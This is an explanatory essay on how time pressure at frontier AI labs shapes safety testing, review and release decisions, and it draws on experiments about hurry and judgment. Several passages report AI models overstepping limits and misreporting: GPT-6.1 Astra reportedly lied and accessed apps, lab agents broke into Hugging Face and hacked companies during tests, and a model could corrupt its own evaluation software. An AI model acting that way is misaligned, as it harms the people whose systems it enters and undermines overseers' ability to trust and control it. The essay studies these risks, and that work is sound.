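# How a Culture of Urgency Affects Safety Judgment in AI Development Teams

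## What a culture of urgency is and which safety decisions it touches

A culture of urgency is a shared expectation in an organization that work should go as fast as possible, even when a task has no deadline. In AI, this culture matters most at the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They release new models every few weeks or months and mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and had another model planned for October. Gangwar (2026) called this pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

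A culture of urgency can affect decisions about what to test, what a result means, whether a risk is acceptable, and whether to raise a concern. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson also blamed a lack of know-how, arguing that the nuclear industry knows how to run dangerous technology carefully and AI companies do not. A lab without that know-how would make mistakes at any speed. A deadline could also do some good by making people drop trivial work and keep what matters.

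### Shortage of time, feeling rushed, haste as a norm, and fatigue

People use "urgency" for at least four things. One is a real shortage of time, as when an evaluation (a test of a model's abilities or behavior, run to judge its risks) needs ten days and the testers have the model for four. An outsider could in principle check this by comparing the schedule with the list of tests. A second is feeling rushed, a state of mind that can occur even when there is plenty of time. "Time pressure" covers both, since it means having, or believing one has, less time than a task needs. The two may need different remedies, though. Six more days would fix the shortage in the example but might do little for a tester whose manager asks for news every hour.

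A norm of haste is shared by the group and persists between deadlines. It can lead someone to skip a check even when nobody asked them to skip it. Fatigue builds up over weeks of long hours, so a tired tester may misread a result even with a free afternoon. If staff work more overtime during a deadline extension, they gain time but also become more tired.

At an AI lab, all four probably occur together, which makes it hard to attribute a particular error to any one of them. This also limits what we can learn from experiments, because a psychologist can give volunteers less time for a task or tell them they are late, but cannot recreate a company culture or three months of overtime in a short experiment.

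Production pressure is a narrower idea from hazardous industries. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Threat*, a short guide for team discussions, defines it as an imbalance in which leaders put work demands, schedule or budget ahead of working safely. The regulator's examples include deadlines based on overly optimistic assumptions, rewards that heavily favour output, and leaders who become less strict about procedures when work falls behind. Another is a slow loss of safety margins under constant tension between production and safety. This loss is harder to notice because no single decision looks reckless.

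Time pressure differs from production pressure, which requires a conflict between output and safety. A budget cut can create production pressure without any deadline. A safety team rushing to finish a safeguard is under time pressure but not production pressure, because its output is safety work. To learn how staff see the balance between output and safety, researchers usually ask about safety climate, which is team members' shared perception of how much their team and managers value safety.

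### The decisions in one release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 gives an unusually full account of one release. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and the reasons for release. Other labs arrange the work differently, but someone at each lab has to make the decisions below. The comments on how haste might affect each step are inferences from the nature of the task, except where Anthropic raised the point.

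Staff first choose which tests to run. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic wrote that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in this area. A lab in that position can build harder tests before release, or release on the old ones and promise better tests later. Rerunning an old test is quicker than building a new one, so a hurried team has a reason to keep a test that is no longer informative. The team must also choose which versions of the model to test. Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, including some without safeguards training, and counted the highest score any of them reached, which was more work than testing only the final version.

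Next the team runs the tests and has to decide how hard to push the model. On one AI research task, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) as with Anthropic's standard one. Testers who had stopped after the standard run would have badly underestimated the model. The testing window is the time testers have with a model before the decision their tests are meant to inform. When it shrinks, an extra run like this is easy to drop.

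Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate the model, to analyse results and to fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful aims could use such access to corrupt the tests meant to expose it. Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent goals in the model. This reasoning is somewhat circular if the evidence came from tests that ran on the same software. The company warned that teams on compressed development timelines "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". It thus connected haste with the soundness of its evaluations, though as a risk it foresees rather than an error it found.

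Developers must then interpret the results, which may conflict. Opus 4.6 outperformed its predecessor across a suite of biology tasks, but in a trial with experts it was slightly less helpful and made critical errors that would have ruined the laboratory procedure. Anthropic concluded that the model fell below its next threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but conceded that this conclusion was less clear than it would like. Developers have to decide whether mixed results like these call for another experiment, and when a launch is close, the interpretation that lets work continue is obviously tempting.

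The lab then compares its findings with its safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. A model crosses one threshold in Anthropic's framework if it could fully do the job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic had set test scores in advance as a simple way to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 exceeded most of them. The company therefore relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model could fully do the job with current or near-future tools, although some thought that sufficiently powerful scaffolding might already bring it close. This step seems particularly exposed to a culture of urgency, because the answer depends on the opinions of colleagues who share that culture.

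The next step is independent review. At Anthropic, three teams test for specific capabilities and write a report, which a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, critiques. That group is independent of the report's writers but not of the company, which also consulted outside experts. A reviewer with doubts must decide how far to press them and whether to escalate them to someone with the power to delay, change or stop the work. If the report arrives late, a thorough reviewer becomes the person holding up the launch. A reviewer who has seen managers ignore earlier warnings has less reason to accept that role.

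Senior people make the release decision. For Opus 4.6, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive determined which set of safeguards the model required, and Anthropic released it under those safeguards. Such decisions can go against a launch, even when the schedule is fast. OpenAI abandoned the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests raised concerns about whether the model stayed within authorised limits and reported its actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). The cancellation came in the same month as the rapid series of GPT-6 launches.

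After release, staff monitor how the model behaves and decide whether a complaint or an odd log entry is an incident, and how soon it needs a fix. These decisions matter more at a company that practises what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. A team that expects to fix problems later may accept less thorough testing before release, and may then be busy with the next launch when the fixes are needed.

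### Models in use before release

A model can do harm before its release, because employees use and test it inside the company, sometimes with fewer protections than the public version. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that such models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Anthropic's Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the evaluation. Anthropic said its models had been running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

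Neither statement is evidence of haste. Testers may switch safeguards off for a good reason, such as measuring what a model can do without them, and Chan said only that the missing protections were "potentially a factor" in some unnamed incidents. The incidents do show that deciding to start using a model internally is a safety judgment. That decision may also get less scrutiny than a launch, because it has no public date and doesn't require a system card to be ready.

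### Where the urgency comes from

Rivals' launches are the most visible source of urgency. Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and three years later OpenAI declared one after Google released Gemini 3. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying of the earlier episode that the company's own chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and that in a different world Google would probably have launched it a few months later.

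Investors add to this pressure. Goldman reported that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion while it burned through cash, and that it needed subscription revenue to keep growing. A company in that position has to care how its newest model compares with its competitors' models. It can still resist the pressure, though. In September, NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing.

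Unlike commercial pressure, the belief that very powerful AI is near also hurries the people whose job is safety. Chan was lead author of a September 2026 paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development, and his coauthors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder of Anthropic. A safety researcher who accepts that warning has reason to prefer a rough safeguard this year to a careful one in three years, even without pressure from managers or investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that researchers would have time to build effective safeguards.

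Some people defend speed for more than commercial reasons. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises Axios's interviews with more than 20 people familiar with discussions at the two labs. It lists the executives' reasons for moving fast: medical breakthroughs, faster science, less inequality, a higher quality of life, and the danger that China overtakes American companies. Amodei has said that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict. An OpenAI spokesperson, answering Robinson, said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". President Trump called the appeals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.

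If the promised benefits are real, delay harms people, including those who would have received a treatment sooner. But this is mainly an argument about the pace of AI over years. It supports cutting a particular week of testing only if such weeks add up to a serious delay, or if a short lag behind a rival is hard to recover from. The executives, at least in this summary, do not address whether either condition holds.

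### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He also promised a new reasoning model for the following week. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

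Accounts of the timing differ. Sources told The Verge that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the date forward because of pressure from competitors (*OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*). According to TechCrunch, some employees had reportedly asked for a later release so that the company could improve the model, which is not expressly a safety concern (*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*).

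OpenAI denied that it had rushed GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, its chief executive for applications, said that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", and that the company had worked on the model for many months. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, noted that outside customers had reportedly been testing it for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before the memo. Simo also told reporters that the model improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety" and that she was proud of the company's fast cadence, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

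These accounts can be reconciled. OpenAI could have finished the model in November and still moved its launch date, by at most about three weeks if the original plan was for December. The reports do not show whether the safety staff lost any time they needed. The customers' weeks of use tested the model's performance, and the work Altman reportedly put off was commercial.

The code red is a clearer example of haste as a norm than of a shortage of time. A week after the launch, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted a "focusing effort" on one topic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). By his account, a code red is a regular management tool for telling employees what they may put aside. Its effect on safety would then depend on whether employees think they may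 put testing aside.

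## Experiments on helping, honesty and speaking up when people are hurried

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) made some students at Princeton Theological Seminary late, left others with time to spare, and compared how the students treated a man who seemed to need help. The idea came from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which two religious officials walk past a man robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help. Darley and Batson imagined that the officials had busier schedules than the Samaritan.

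### The seminary experiment

Each student read a short text, either the parable or a passage about which jobs suit seminary graduates, and prepared a talk of three to five minutes about it. An assistant then said that the building was short of space and sent the student next door to record the talk, with one of three messages about the time. The route led through an alley, where a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. If anyone stopped, he said that he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill and needed only to rest.

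The man was working with the researchers but did not know which message each student had heard. He scored each student from 0 to 5. Students got a 0 if they failed to notice that he might need help, a 1 if they noticed but did nothing, and a 2 if they told someone else about him. They got a 3 if they stopped to ask if he needed help, a 4 if they took him indoors, and a 5 if they refused to leave him or insisted on taking him somewhere else, such as the infirmary. Darley and Batson counted any score of 2 or more as help.

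| What the assistant told the student | Students | Offered help | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| There would be a few minutes' wait next door | 8 | 5 (63%) | 3.0 |
| The other assistant was ready, so please go right over | 22 | 10 (45%) | 1.8 |
| The student was already late and should hurry | 10 | 1 (10%) | 0.7 |

The group sizes follow from the averages Darley and Batson published. They are uneven partly because of a mistake in the random assignment, and two are tiny. If two more of the late students had stopped, their rate would have been 30%. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. At least one popular account, Lyons-Padilla's *Take Time to Be a Good Samaritan*, makes the result look firmer than it is. It describes 67 students in two conditions, but that is the number who filled in the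 first questionnaire. Only 40 supplied the results, and more than half of those were in the middle group, which the account leaves out.

In Darley and Batson's experiment, 10 of the 19 students assigned to speak about the Good Samaritan parable helped the man, compared with 6 of the 21 given the careers passage. Darley and Batson concluded that thinking about the parable did not increase helping, and noted that several students on their way to speak about it had stepped over him. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald disputed the no-effect conclusion in a 1975 reanalysis. The blog post *Good Samaritans in experiments* makes a similar objection, that a non-significant difference in so small a sample is not evidence that the true effect is zero. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points less helping with the parable to about 54 points more. Some of the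 difference may also be due to chance in how students were assigned, since 5 of the 19 parable students were in the unhurried group, compared with 3 of the 21 others.

The experiment therefore leaves open whether a reminder of one's principles helps. An AI lab's published commitment to safety is roughly comparable to the parable, and this study does not prove that such commitments have no effect when people are hurried. Nor does it rule out a moderate influence of character, because although none of the three measures of religious outlook predicted who would help, the sample was only 40 people.

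### Callousness or conflict

Interviews afterwards suggested two ways hurry might have kept students from helping. Almost all the hurried students said the man had possibly needed help, but many had not realized this while they were near him. Darley and Batson thought that time pressure had kept these students from seeing that they had an ethical decision to make. Other students seemed agitated after the encounter and had apparently decided not to stop. They were hurrying because a researcher was waiting for them, and Darley and Batson wrote that "conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop." But these accounts came after the fact, from people who had a reason to say they hadn't realized the man needed help rather than admit they had knowingly walked past him.

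Batson and other colleagues tested the conflict explanation in *Failure to Help When in a Hurry* (1978). Students on their way to an appointment again came across someone in distress, but the researchers varied both whether the student was late and how much the experimenter depended on the student's arrival. Hurried students were much less likely to stop when they believed the experimenter needed them than when they thought their arrival mattered little. They seem to have had two obligations and kept the one they had already accepted. Indifferent students in a hurry would have walked past in either case. This experiment was also small, so it supports the explanation but does not settle it.

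Suppose an engineer at an AI lab finds an odd evaluation result the afternoon before a launch. Colleagues have given up their weekend, and a manager has promised customers a date. If the conflict explanation is right, telling the engineer that safety matters may add little, because the engineer already agrees but carries on out of loyalty to the people waiting. It would help more for the launch team to say that the launch can wait, since that removes part of the conflict. But if the engineer is moving too fast to see the result as a safety question, neither message will help.

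Engineers at a lab may also feel a stronger pull towards the launch than the students in the alley felt towards the person waiting for them. The students were a few feet from the person in need and could not see the person waiting. Engineers can see the launch team, while the people whom a flawed model might harm are hypothetical. This is an inference from comparing the two settings.

Knowing about the effect does not seem to make people expect it. In *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error* (Pietromonaco and Nisbett, 1982), people read about the seminary experiment and then predicted who would help in similar situations. They generalized only weakly from the experiment. A manager who has heard of the study might still assume that conscientious staff will speak up no matter how late the launch is.

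### Choosing not to look

The man in the doorway was in plain view, but safety testers often have to decide whether to go looking for a problem. In *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!*, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2022) studied a simple version of that decision with small sums of money. Participants could take €8 and leave a stranger with €2, or take €5 and give the stranger €5. Question marks hid the stranger's amounts unless the participant clicked a button, which was free. Some participants had unlimited time, while others had eight seconds and lost €1 if they overran.

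Without a time limit, 58% of participants clicked to see what the stranger would get, compared with 26% under the limit. The limit also raised the share who took the €8 from 66% to 87%, mostly because people who had not looked nearly always took it. Jarke-Neuert and Lohse also ran a version that displayed the stranger's payments from the start. In that version, 53% took the €8 without a limit and 59% took it with one, which was not a detectable difference. Time pressure made people less likely to find out about the harm, but not clearly more willing to cause it knowingly.

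One explanation is that a time limit gives people an excuse for not knowing. To test this, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse ran a follow-up in which they hid the participant's own payment and showed the stranger's. Not looking was no longer morally dubious, so nobody needed an excuse, yet people under time pressure still avoided the information. The researchers concluded that finding out can create a dilemma, which people with only seconds left prefer to avoid.

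A week of testing takes far more effort than a free click, so people have a much better reason to skip it. But if the same mechanism applies, hurried teams would be most likely to skip optional tests whose bad results would force somebody to make a hard decision. For example, a hurried team could have skipped the extra scaffold run on Claude Opus 4.6 without feeling that it had ignored a warning.

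### Cooperation and honesty against the clock

Rand, Greene and Nowak argued in 2012 that people become less selfish when they have no time to think, because everyday life teaches most people to cooperate and overriding that habit takes deliberation. In their game, four strangers each received $4 and could put any part of it into a common pool, which the researchers doubled and split equally. The group did best if everyone gave everything, but each dollar returned only 50 cents to the person who gave it. Players who had to decide within 10 seconds gave more than players who had to wait at least that long.

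In the original experiment, about half the players in the hurried group missed the time limit, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, and 65.9% of the hurried group took too long. Among players who kept to the time rules, the hurried group gave 10.4 percentage points more of their money than the group that had to wait. With everyone included, the hurried group gave 0.4 percentage points less, which is effectively no difference. People who decide quickly tend to be more generous anyway, so excluding slow players from the hurried group raises its average.

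Rand replied that the result was ambiguous, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*. It could reflect a bias in who remained or a real effect of time pressure, and Rand thought further analysis supported the second explanation. Because two thirds of people missed the deadline, the experiment is certainly a weak test of deadlines. Still, the instruction did speed people up, since the hurried group took roughly half as long as the other group on average in all but one of the laboratories. Overall, the hurried group gave no more than the other group.

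Studies of haste at AI labs face the same problem. Comparing teams that met a tight deadline with teams that had longer would leave out the teams that missed the deadline, and some of those may have been late because they stopped to check something.

The evidence on honesty is no firmer. In *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. The researchers could not identify individual liars, but a group average well above 3.5 almost certainly meant that some people had lied. They found more cheating when people had little time, and concluded that people automatically act in their own interest unless they have time to decide and no ready justification for lying. Each of their two experiments had only 72 participants. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues repeated the second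 experiment twice, with 428 and then 297 people, and reported in 2020 that time pressure had not increased cheating in either. Some researchers using other tasks have found more honesty under time pressure, and others have found no effect.

Jarke-Neuert and Lohse cite a 2020 meta-analysis (a pooling of many experiments) which found that limiting people's capacity to deliberate had, on average, about zero effect on how much money they gave away. On this evidence, hurry does not generally make people more selfish or dishonest. A lab has more reason to worry about what its hurried staff notice, what they choose to find out, and whom they feel they would be letting down.

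### Reporting a defect in a software project

In one experiment, urgency made people more willing to raise a problem. Park, Im and Keil (2008), in *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, studied people's reluctance to report bad news about a troubled project, known as the "mum effect". Park's dissertation, *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (2007), presents an earlier version of the study and gives the procedure in detail. Students at an American university imagined being on a team that was building software for an important customer. One of the software's two core modules had a serious problem. Half the students read that delivery was due within a month and that the team had to fix the defects soon to avoid a delay. The rest read that it was due within 12 months and that there was no particular urgency. The scenarios also varied whether the student or an outside vendor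 was responsible for the faulty module.

Park and colleagues used a model that breaks reporting into steps. A person judges whether the news ought to reach management, then whether they are personally responsible for passing it on, and these judgments shape how willing they are to report it. Urgency increased willingness to report, but only indirectly, through the earlier judgments. Having a vendor to blame also increased it, both directly and indirectly. The researchers suggested that managers could encourage reports by stressing how little time remains to correct defects before delivery.

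"Urgency" meant different things in the two experiments, so this result may not contradict the seminary result. Nobody rushed the software students while they read the scenario and filled in the questionnaire. In the scenario, the defect needed quick attention, and reporting it offered the best hope of delivering on time. The seminary students, however, would have arrived even later if they had stopped to help the man.

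Both situations can arise at an AI lab. An engineer who reports a broken safeguard a month before launch may help the team launch on time, but reporting it the night before can only threaten the launch date. A deadline might therefore encourage reports early in a schedule and discourage them near the end, though neither experiment tested this.

The software experiment also has weaknesses. Even the students with 12 months felt fairly pressed, rating the urgency at about 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.4 for those with one month. Park also excluded 33 of the 192 students because they failed a check on whether the scenario had registered as intended or did not finish the questionnaire. Excluding people for failing such a check carries some of the risk that made the cooperation result hard to interpret, although Park excluded a much smaller share.

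### From the laboratory to escalation at work

In another of Park's experiments, participants imagined finding a serious bug a week before release. The versions ranged from a bug that would bankrupt one client in a billion to one that could give lethal doses of radiation to 99% of the patients treated. Every version described a boss who disliked hearing about possible bugs and a company that had fired people for reporting them. Participants still rated their willingness to tell the boss immediately at about 5.5 out of 7, on average across the versions. They risked nothing by answering this way, and some would presumably have hesitated if their jobs had really been at stake.

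Escalation also means confronting a senior person who may later decide on the employee's pay or promotion. The man in the alley and the stranger behind the question marks had no such power. Park's remaining experiment, another role-play, comes closer to this problem. It was published in a journal as *Organizational silence and whistle blowing on IT projects* (2009). Company structures and policies, managers' practices, and demographic differences between employees and top managers all contributed to a "climate of silence", which in turn affected willingness to report. This climate is closer to a culture of urgency than a single deadline is, because it concerns what employees have learned to expect from the people above them.

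A person's job probably matters too. The seminary students had no special duty to the man, whereas an AI lab pays its safety staff to look for problems. If feeling personally responsible makes people more willing to report, haste might be more likely to silence a product engineer who happens to notice a problem than a tester whose job is to find it. But the launch team may be waiting for that tester's approval, and the 1978 experiment suggests that people find it hardest to stop when someone is depending on them.

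Brief experiments also do not measure the effects of a year of rushed launches, after which people may have learned to work well at that pace or given up objecting. Park's experiments varied the deadline and the climate of silence separately, so they do not show whether a short deadline still encourages people to report problems when their managers do not want to hear about them.

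## Experiments on finding errors and weighing evidence under time pressure

A tester has to find a problem before anyone can report it, and people tend to make more mistakes when they decide faster. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) note in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* that biologists have seen this speed-accuracy trade-off even in ants and bumblebees. Psychologists often describe the trade-off with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a decision.

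### Settling for less evidence

Suppose someone must decide whether a system is safe or dangerous. They keep a running total, which rises when a piece of evidence points to danger and falls when it points to safety. They decide "dangerous" if the total reaches an upper bound, +a, and "safe" if it reaches a lower bound, −a. The drift, v, is the average speed at which the evidence pushes the total towards the right answer, and s is the amount of random noise. If the total starts at zero, then:

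error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. A person in a hurry can lower a, settling for less evidence. With v and s both equal to 1, lowering a from 1.5 to 0.75 cuts the mean decision time from 1.36 to 0.48 units and raises the error rate from 4.7% to 18.2%. Extra time brings diminishing returns, since doubling a from 1.5 to 3 more than doubles the decision time but can lower the error rate by at most the remaining 4.7 percentage points.

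Hurry does more damage if the person already leans towards one answer. In the last column of this table, the total starts at −0.375, slightly towards "safe", although the system is dangerous.

| Bound (a) | Mean time, neutral start | Errors, neutral start | Dangers missed, leaning towards "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.99 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.48 | 18.2% | 44.5% |

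The bias is the same size in every row. A careful person usually gathers enough evidence to overcome it, but a hurried person misses the danger almost half the time.

Pressure could also reduce the drift, for instance if worry makes a tester take in less from each result. Halving v while keeping a at 1.5 gives the same 18.2% error rate as the hurried case above, but the decision takes 1.91 units, four times as long. A slow decision can therefore be as error-prone as a hurried one, and the error rate alone does not show whether people stopped too early or read the evidence badly.

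A week-long evaluation of an AI model only loosely resembles the situation these equations describe, in which one person makes a quick judgment from a single stream of evidence of steady quality. Evaluators choose what evidence to collect, and running a test for longer does not help if the test cannot detect the problem. Several people share the judgment, and a manager may set their deadline. The equations also treat both kinds of mistake alike, although releasing a dangerous model and delaying a safe one have very different consequences. The percentages therefore do not apply to an AI lab, but the direction of the effect might. Experiments on longer tasks give some idea of how often it does.

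### Software testing and review

Kuutila and colleagues screened 5,414 sources and reviewed 102 papers on time pressure in software engineering. Most of the experiments and company studies that measured results showed that people under pressure worked faster and produced lower quality. Seven results showed faster work under pressure, two showed a speed benefit only up to a point, and two showed slower work. Quality fell in nine results and rose in three. Two of the three gains were so small that chance could easily explain them, and the third was a simple correlation across company projects. This count gives a small student experiment as much weight as a large one, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. The reviewers suspected that quality fell simply because people spent less time on the work.

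An experiment in *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014) supports that suspicion. The researchers asked 54 students at Aalto University in Finland to read the requirements for a cash machine or an online shop, list any defects in them, and design tests for the finished software. Most students did the task twice, once with time pressure and once without. To create the pressure, the researchers multiplied each student's score by a number that shrank by the minute, from 1.8 for finishing in five minutes to 1 at 45 minutes and 0.2 at 85 minutes.

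Hurried students found 5.9 defects an hour, compared with 4.3 for the others, and they also earned more test-design points per hour. They found slightly fewer defects in total (4.32 compared with 4.77), and their test designs were about equally good; neither difference was statistically significant. For defects, though, the data fit anything from a small gain to a moderate loss, so the experiment does not show that hurry was harmless. Students who spent longer found more defects, but those who felt more hurried did not find fewer. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that pressure reduced the number of defects found only by shortening the work, not by making the students less capable. In drift-diffusion terms, the students stopped earlier but read the evidence equally well.

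Defects per hour is a poor measure for a safety evaluation, where a single missed problem may matter more than all the others together, though it suits a company that will fix the remaining bugs later. The experiment also put only mild pressure on students, since none faced a fixed deadline and the points at stake were under 4% of the course total.

In *More testers*, an experiment on manual testing by Mäntylä and Itkonen, a fixed time limit more clearly reduced the number of defects each tester found, though hurried testers found more per hour. By pooling the findings of several hurried testers, the researchers calculated that such a group could find 71% more defects for the same total effort, because different people notice different things, but someone would have to remove the duplicates. Mäntylä later acknowledged that the hurried and unhurried groups had worked in unequal settings, which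 makes these figures less certain.

An AI lab short on time could apply the same idea by giving a model to ten testers for one day instead of one tester for ten days. This might work well for problems that a new tester can spot in an hour. It would do little to uncover problems that a tester can find only after spending a week building a better scaffold, because all ten testers would run out of time first.

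On some tasks, people under time pressure get less done correctly without working any faster. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment by Topi and colleagues in which people wrote database queries. Those with less time wrote fewer correct queries in total, and no more per minute, than those with more time. Topi and colleagues suggested that the participants had no good way to speed up the work. Much of the thinking in an evaluation, such as working out why a model gave a strange answer, may be just as hard to speed up.

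### Testing what one already expects

Besides finding fewer errors, hurried people might look in the wrong places. Software testers tend to check that a program does what its specification describes and neglect what it leaves out. If a phone number field is supposed to accept digits, they type in digits, and few try a plus sign. This is a form of confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence that supports an existing belief.

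Salman and colleagues tested whether time pressure strengthens testers' tendency to check that software follows its specification rather than test cases beyond it. They asked master's students in Finland to design tests for a music application, which had taken people about 45 minutes in a trial run. One group of 21 had 30 minutes and regular reminders of the time, and another group of 21 had an hour. The first group felt much more hurried, but its tests did not favor the specification significantly more. The unhurried group wrote 21 more tests that followed the specification than the hurried group did, and the two groups wrote almost the same number that went beyond it.

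This null result offers limited reassurance because both groups wrote so few tests of unspecified behaviour that time pressure could hardly have reduced the number. The extra half hour mostly produced more tests of specified behaviour. If safety testers behave similarly, more time might lead them to try more prompts from the list of known dangers without making more attempts to find unlisted ones.

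Time pressure has strengthened confirmation bias in other experiments. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathologists working with AI, contrasts Salman's result with an experiment by Ask and Granhag, in which hurried criminal investigators relied more on their first beliefs and less on later evidence. It also cites work by Hernandez and Preston, who found that time pressure had a similar effect on legal judgments. The investigators and jurors had to weigh new information against a view they had already formed, whereas Salman's students were inventing tests and had no evidence to weigh. Haste may therefore do more harm when a team interprets a surprising result than when it writes the test plan, although none of these experiments compared the two.

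### Radiologists, doctors and auditors

In 2015, Sokolovskaya and colleagues tested the effect of speed on five radiologists, who, unlike students in an experiment, look for abnormalities for a living. Each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and 12 at about twice that speed. The group missed something major in 6 of the 60 scans read at normal speed and 16 of the 60 read at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. With so few radiologists, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that professional skill did not make it safe to read twice as fast.

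Experiments in which doctors diagnose written cases have had mixed results. ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) gave 42 doctors in specialist training eight cases each, and told one group after every case that they were behind schedule. These doctors spent about 96 seconds on a case, compared with 152 for the others, and their average accuracy was 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.51. Norman and colleagues (2014) asked about 200 trainee doctors to work either quickly or carefully. The quick group spent roughly 20 seconds less on each case, and both groups got about 45% of the diagnoses right.

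The doctors in the later study lost more time, which may be enough to explain the difference. They were also repeatedly told that they were late, whereas Norman's participants were only told to be quick. If the reminders distracted the doctors, they both read the evidence less well and stopped sooner. Neither experiment separated the effect of losing time from the effect of feeling late.

Auditors, who search company accounts for errors and fraud, are perhaps closer to AI evaluators, since they work through large amounts of material and write a report that others are waiting for. Mäntylä and colleagues cite an experiment by McDaniel in which 179 professional auditors worked more efficiently but less effectively under time pressure, much like the manual software testers. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues,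 2017) describes another experiment, by Bowrin and King, in which performance fell as pressure rose, and fell further on the more complex of two tasks. The same review cites evidence that experienced auditors make fewer errors under pressure.

Overall, the results from professionals are more worrying for a hurried lab than those from students. They cannot be used to estimate how much hurrying would worsen an evaluation, because a radiologist who misses a tumour has looked at the right scan, while an evaluator can also miss a dangerous ability by never running the test that would reveal it.

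### Groups that settle early

Decisions about releasing a model usually involve a group, and groups often fail to use information that only some members have, even when nobody is hurrying them. In a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, groups of four chose between candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups picked the best candidate. When each member saw only a misleading selection of the facts, fewer than a quarter did, although the group together still had all of them. Members mostly discussed information they already shared and information that supported their first preference.

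Karau and Kelly argued in the 1990s that time pressure narrows a group's attention to whatever seems most useful for finishing. If the task is to reach a decision, members state their preferences early and look for agreement. A fact that only one person knows takes time to explain and may reopen a question the group thought it had settled, so it is easy to leave out. Time pressure had a similar effect in a negotiation experiment that Mäntylä and colleagues cite, in which hurried negotiators relied more on stereotypes and reached poorer agreements.

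In an experiment reported in 1999, Kelly and Karau varied both the time pressure on groups and the option that members' information led them to favour before they met. Time pressure could improve or worsen the decision, depending on that initial preference, probably because hurried groups tend to keep the preference they start with. A short meeting gives a majority that starts with the right answer less chance to talk itself out of it, but also gives a lone member with contrary evidence less chance to change the minds of a majority that starts with the wrong one.

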